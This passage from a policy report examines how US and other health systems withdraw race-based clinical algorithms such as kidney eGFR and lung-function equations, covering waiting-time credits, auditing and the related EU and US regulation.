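The 109 patients got back a total of 298 years of waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. (One passage in the paper swaps the mean and median.) By July 2024, 27 of them had a new kidney. Other hospitals have reported giving credit to between 26% and 54% of the candidates they reviewed. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received credit in the first year.

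Some of the 104 had probably lost no time to the coefficient. A man who first learns that he has kidney disease when he needs emergency dialysis has no earlier test, and he lost time because he hadn't seen a doctor. Others may have had the right test at a clinic or commercial laboratory whose records Northwestern couldn't see. Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that some clinics have erased old results calculated with the race term, which would destroy the only evidence a patient could use. For this reason, an institution that withdraws a rule should keep the rule's old outputs, even if they are embarrassing.

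The need for records favours people who already had good care. Jesse Schold, who led the national study that Glasgow describes, points out that patients with better access to doctors have more blood tests on file. The Northwestern data don't show this clearly, since patients with and without credit had similar insurance, education and neighbourhoods. But that study included only patients who had reached a transplant list.

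A patient who receives no credit can also end up worse off than before. When 109 people at a hospital move up the queue, they pass patients who received no credit, including Black candidates with no records. The rise of 5.3 per 1,000 would not show this because it is an average over all Black candidates.

Hospitals also differ in how thoroughly they search for old results. Some asked referring doctors and encouraged patients to check their own files, while others searched only their own systems. In 2025, an OPTN committee proposed that each programme write down which sources it searches, keep evidence of the search, and tell every candidate whether it found anything. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that most respondents supported the plan. The main objection, from transplant hospitals and several of the network's own committees, was the work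 of notifying everyone who had joined since January 2024. The committee kept that requirement but gave programmes a year to meet it.

The same proposal would require programmes to confirm each candidate's race, because candidates registered as White are not considered for credit. The race-free equation doesn't use race, but the redress depends on it. Patients of mixed ancestry are the most likely to lose out, if one clinic recorded them as Black when calculating their eGFR and the transplant programme later recorded them as something else.

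The credit also changes the waiting-time records. If a woman joined the list in January 2022, received 1.7 years of credit and had a transplant in July 2023, her official wait was 3.2 years, although she spent 1.5 years on the list. An auditor comparing average waits before and after the policy could conclude that Black patients had started to wait longer. The registry needs to keep both the actual listing date and the credited start date.

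Backdating can't help anyone who is not on a list. It doesn't compensate the 26 Northwestern patients who already had a transplant, though they may have spent extra years on dialysis before it. In the year before the race-free rule, 1,393 Black candidates died while waiting or soon after leaving the list. Nobody knows how many of them would have received a kidney in time with an earlier start date. Even less is known about people who became too ill for surgery before a doctor referred them, because they never appeared in the registry. Many of those affected don't know that the equation existed. Craig Merritt, a patient interviewed for The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), spent three years on dialysis without knowing about the equation.

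Some patients have gone to court instead. Anthony Randall, a Black transplant candidate in California, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center on behalf of himself and others in the same position, according to a case summary by Midpage (2024). In February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether to let the case proceed as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). The same month, a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's civil rights claim against UNOS to go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. Money could in principle help people whom a better place in the queue can't, but each claimant would probably have to show that the coefficient caused the delay, which the transplant network did not require of its candidates.

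## Carrying out a withdrawal: who decides, what stays in use and what the law requires

The transplant network could ban the old kidney equations from a single date because it sets the rules for every US transplant programme. Most decision rules have no single body with that authority over them. A hospital that wants to stop using a rule has to find every copy, get the right people to agree, choose what clinicians will use instead, and arrange to measure what happens afterwards.

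In 2021, New York City's health department formed a coalition of health systems to do this for three calculators. Its members set up 16 teams, each responsible for one calculator. The department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) reports their progress as of November 2023.

| Calculator | Teams | Position in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 6 | All six had adopted a race-free equation |
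| Lung function | 3 | One had switched in at least one hospital, and two planned to |
| Birth after caesarean | 7 | None used the old version; three had built the new one into their records software, two discouraged it and two rarely used a calculator |

The foreword sums this up as one of three algorithms changed across seven health systems, which doesn't quite match the team counts. The kidney teams had the easiest job. *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, a Digital Medicine Society toolkit that draws on the coalition's work, reports that national kidney organisations had endorsed the replacement and that some hospitals had switched before joining.

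### Finding every copy

A kidney equation can run in a laboratory's reporting software, a hospital's electronic records, a drug-dosing guide and a portable blood analyser. Suppose a hospital updates the equation in its laboratory but not in its emergency department's analyser. The 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6 would get an eGFR of 20.8 in the emergency department and 19.1 from the laboratory the next day, even though his kidneys hadn't changed. Only the second result would qualify him to start accumulating waiting time.

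Some analysers are hard to update. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that two clinicians who had been through the change advised treating the analyser's result as a workaround and sending a blood sample to the laboratory at least once a year. This limits the damage, but the analyser still applies the old rule.

Outside laboratories and referring clinics can also bring an old equation back into a hospital that has removed it. A search therefore has to cover them, along with guidelines, teaching materials and insurers' coverage criteria. Nobody in California keeps a consistent inventory of such tools. A brief for the California Health Care Foundation found that well-known kidney and lung tools had received attention, while a "long tail" of lesser-known ones remained in laboratory reference ranges, vendors' software and departmental protocols.

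Other rules may use the withdrawn rule's output. At MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, pharmacy leaders initially resisted the new kidney equation because of its effect on drug doses. PREVENT, the race-free heart-risk calculator, takes estimated kidney function (eGFR) as an input. If a hospital's software supplies an eGFR from an old equation that includes race, a Black patient's kidneys look healthier and the predicted heart risk is lower, so race still affects the prediction.

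For each rule, the inventory should list every cutoff, formula and form that depends on it. A hospital can revise its own dosing guide but not a federal disability programme that requires a race-based lung equation, so it may have to keep the equation for that programme's forms after removing it from patient care.

### Who can order the change

The Veterans Health Administration changed its kidney equation by national order. List and colleagues describe how the agency's kidney and laboratory programmes planned the switch together. The Pittsburgh hospital changed within 30 days of the new equation's publication, and every VA laboratory had to follow by 1 April 2022.

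Lung testing came under a different national office. Not every VA specialty has central control over its clinical guidance, and List and colleagues say that changes often depend on a clinician willing to campaign for them. In Chicago, a hospital committee campaigned for the change. Sporn, Conner and colleagues (2024) report in *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* that their hospital switched to race-neutral norms in August 2022, eight months before the American Thoracic Society recommended them. Their regional network unanimously approved the change in March 2023, and six of its eight facilities then switched. The national office waited while it analysed VA data and planned focus groups with veterans.

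Sporn and colleagues object to the delay. They accept that the new equations could exclude some Black patients from cancer surgery and cause some White veterans to lose disability benefits, but argue for assessing both groups in better ways instead. Their argument would be more persuasive if the better assessments were ready on the day of the switch. A hospital can add an exercise test before surgery, but it cannot change disability rules. Waiting also has drawbacks. Veterans near a cutoff keep getting the old result, and the same veteran can be classified as having normal lungs at one VA hospital and impaired lungs at another.

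Elsewhere, approval usually passes through several departments. The nurse practitioner who led the kidney change at MultiCare went first to the diversity committee and the laboratory, then to kidney specialists, hormone specialists and emergency doctors, and finally to several executive committees. In California, responsibility is divided among clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers, and any of them can wait for another to act. Two New York systems that wanted to change their lung equation waited for the American Thoracic Society to issue its recommendation, then immediately began planning.

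The cost of equipment further delayed the change in lung testing. Old spirometers came programmed with the race-specific equations, so some hospitals had to buy new machines. This was hardest for safety-net hospitals, which treat patients regardless of their ability to pay. By 2024, eight institutions in the coalition had chosen to work on lung function, but five were still planning.

### Deletion, replacement or judgement

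Deleting a race term is the quickest option, but it can make a formula less accurate. When Inker and colleagues tested the 2009 kidney equation without its race coefficient, it was less accurate for Black participants. Replacing the formula requires a tested successor and often new thresholds, such as the lower statin thresholds that accompanied PREVENT.

The third option is to return to unaided judgement. Two New York systems discouraged the new birth calculator because their leaders thought its use of body mass index and hypertension was still biased. The coalition's birth group turned to shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient together weigh the risks and the patient's preferences. That suits a choice between two reasonable options, but it doesn't eliminate bias. The New York clinicians reported little use of the calculator, but according to the toolkit, race still often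 influenced their counselling.

A clinician who privately thinks a Black woman has a poor chance of a vaginal birth leaves no score for an auditor to examine. A hospital that drops the calculator should therefore record which options the clinician offered and why. Clinicians can't practically rely on judgement alone for kidney function, because transplant listing and many drug doses require a number.

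The toolkit advises hospitals to make sure that nobody can use the old rule "under any circumstances". That is right for patient care but too strict for auditing, because auditors need the old formula, thresholds and version history to work out what the rule's output would have been.

### Setting the date and preparing the comparison

Calculating both formulas for every patient, in the year before the switch and the year after, lets an analyst find the people whose advice changed. In the invented example below, a hospital switches from an old kidney equation to a new one and refers patients for transplant assessment at an eGFR of 20 or lower.

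| Patients | Referred, year before | Referred, year after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or lower on both equations | 50% | 55% |
| Above 20 on the old, 20 or lower on the new | 10% | 30% |

Referrals rose by 20 percentage points among patients whose advice changed and by 5 among those whose advice didn't, so the estimated effect of the switch is 15 points. This assumes that without it, referrals would have risen equally in both groups. A hospital that reported only its total number of referrals could not separate the effect from the general rise.

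Besides the log that any audit needs, the hospital should start recording the following before the date of the switch:

- both formulas' results and the patient's recorded race
- how often clinicians look at the result, and what cutoff they apply
- outcomes that the formula doesn't define, such as deaths, complications and time to a transplant
- the date on which each site and each piece of software changed

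Counting how often clinicians use a rule takes little effort and can save a lot of work. Some New York teams chose the birth calculator and only then learned that hardly anyone used it.

A system with several hospitals can get a better estimate by switching them in random order. The two facilities in the Chicago region's VA network that had not switched are a weaker comparison because they may differ from the other six.

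The toolkit's five main measures for kidney function include the prevalence of kidney disease and the number of patients who change stage. Both change on the day the laboratory changes its equation, even if no doctor treats anyone differently. Referrals and prescriptions show whether care changed, and complications and deaths can show whether patients did better.

### Telling patients

A lower eGFR looks like bad news, even though it can bring a patient closer to a transplant. One New York patient refused for several visits to accept that a lower number could be better. At Cook County Health in Chicago, doctors had difficult conversations with patients newly classed as having kidney disease under the new equation, and explained the change as a correction. Michelle Estrella, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, found that even small shifts can worry patients who follow their results closely.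 Laboratories could help by recalculating earlier results with the new equation and printing them beside the originals.

Some patients also need to know that an old result may have led to a wrong decision, and whether that decision can still be corrected, as with the transplant network's waiting-time credits. Of the 16 New York teams, 81% submitted a plan for evaluating the change, but only 44% submitted one for engaging patients.

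### What the coalitions measured

The New York evaluation provides good evidence about which equations hospitals adopted, but little evidence about patients. Most members were still evaluating the change in late 2023. One published a study that recalculated old kidney results, and another described a similar unpublished review. Two reported that their overall caesarean rates had fallen since they began work on the birth calculator, but the evaluation gives no figures or comparison group.

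The Philadelphia-area coalition, which the insurer Independence Blue Cross convened in 2023, reported larger numbers. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, 12 health systems agreed to stop using race adjustments in four tools. DELCO.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* lists the tools as the three calculators from New York and a guideline on anaemia in pregnancy. The coalition credits the new kidney equation with moving 721 patients onto or up the transplant list, 63 of whom received a kidney in 2023.

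These figures don't measure the coalition's effect. The transplant network's ban on the old equations and its waiting-time credits would have required hospitals to do much of this work anyway. The figure of 721 also combines newly listed patients with people who moved up the list, and some of the 63 would probably have had a transplant in 2023 without the change.

The coalition was still working on ten other clinical tools, including a heart-risk calculator and the STONE score. It had also lobbied to remove race from the Kidney Donor Risk Index, a formula that the transplant network uses to judge the quality of donated kidneys and that no single hospital could have changed.

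### Keeping race in the records

Removing race from a rule doesn't require removing it from patients' records, and auditors need it there. The VA's opioid-risk tool, STORM, does not use race. When VA analysts compared its predictions for 4.2 million patients with what happened the following year, they found that its errors differed by race. They could not have discovered this if the VA had stopped recording race.

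In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one that staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used this information in its mortality ratings of dialysis centres. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes how the ratings could change without it. Researchers used records of 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020, when the forms still included race, to calculate each rating with and without this information.

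When race was left out, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients almost disappeared, though the care patients received had not changed.

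Ratings like these compare a centre's deaths with the number a formula predicts for its mix of patients. The direction of the change implies that the formula predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients who were not Black. In this invented example, 40% of patients nationally are Black, and the formula with race predicts 15 deaths a year per 100 Black patients and 20 per 100 others. The formula without race therefore predicts 18 per 100 for both groups.

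| Per 100 patients | Centre A, 80% Black | Centre B, 10% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 17 | 19 |
| Expected, with race | 16 | 19.5 |
| Expected, without race | 18 | 18 |
| Rating with race | Worse than expected | Better than expected |
| Rating without race | Better than expected | Worse than expected |

It isn't obvious which rating is fairer. If Black patients live longer on dialysis for reasons unrelated to the centres, centre A's patients are dying more often than similar patients elsewhere, and the rating without race doesn't show this. But if centre A's patients are also poorer, and the formula doesn't account for that, the rating with race may penalise the centre for the effects of poverty. Researchers need to know patients' race to investigate either possibility.

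The study is a simulation because Medicare had not made clear how it would calculate future ratings. If the form continues to omit race, nobody will be able to use newer versions to repeat the comparison.

A hospital can keep race in a restricted field that auditors can see but the calculator can't read. Without that field, the hospital couldn't check whether its race-free rule treats groups equally. Some patients may still distrust the reason for asking, and recorded race can be wrong. European data-protection law restricts the use of information on ethnic origin, with some exceptions. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

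### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The provider, usually the developer or the company that sells the system, must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain.

This covers fewer cases than it might seem to. A rule with fixed coefficients does not continue to learn, even if its use changes the records its developers later refit it on. A simple formula such as the birth calculator may not count as an AI system. Under the classification rules in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, medical software is generally high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

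Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. According to the Act's explanation, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this should help providers deal with the risks of systems that keep learning, and providers must also report serious incidents such as deaths. Neither duty guarantees that a provider will notice a harmful self-fulfilling rule. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC rose as more patients died, and each death would have looked like a correct prediction rather than an incident.

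Users must keep a system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Anyone auditing a ten-year heart-risk score would need them for much longer.

If a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. In the Act, "withdrawal" means stopping further supply, which is narrower than its meaning in this report. Taking a system out of use in hospitals that already have it is a "recall". Hospitals that have reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider.

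These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main high-risk obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that control access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, but in practice it probably doesn't apply yet either, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them. Meanwhile, the EU's medical device regulation still covers software that counts as a medical device, and it has its own requirements for monitoring and corrective action.

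### US rules on planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A company normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve specified changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

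Such a plan could authorise naive refitting. For example, it might let a company refit a rule every year if the new version predicts recent outcomes at least as well as the old one. A new version that gives patients lower scores only because treatment worked would pass this test, and doctors might then stop treating patients who still need treatment. A safer plan would require test data from a holdout set, or a correction for treatment.

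Many calculators don't need FDA authorisation. Federal law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, mainly where clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. A published formula may well qualify for this exclusion.

### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". These include formulas, equations and calculators as well as AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

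*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in AGORA, also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had to comply by 1 May 2025.

The duty to identify tools covers more than those with race coefficients. All four race-free replacements use age, and most use sex, so hospitals still have to identify them. The duty doesn't cover a tool that uses none of the listed characteristics, even if its errors differ by race, though the general prohibition could still apply. The regulation doesn't automatically require a hospital to withdraw a rule, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in a letter that the regulation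 doesn't prescribe the steps for identifying risk.

HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on 2 June, confirms that the regulation remains in force except for some provisions on gender identity, which a federal court in Mississippi struck down on 22 October 2025. HHS said when it published the notice that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. How actively it will do so is less certain. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology pointed out that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganising.

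A separate change in July 2026 ended liability for unequal effects under HHS's Title VI regulations. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. The change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge explains, so the duties on decision tools remain. But the change also deleted a requirement for organisations that had discriminated to act to overcome the effects, and a provision that let them consider race to reach underserved groups. This could make hospitals more cautious about redress that depends on race, such as the waiting-time credits.
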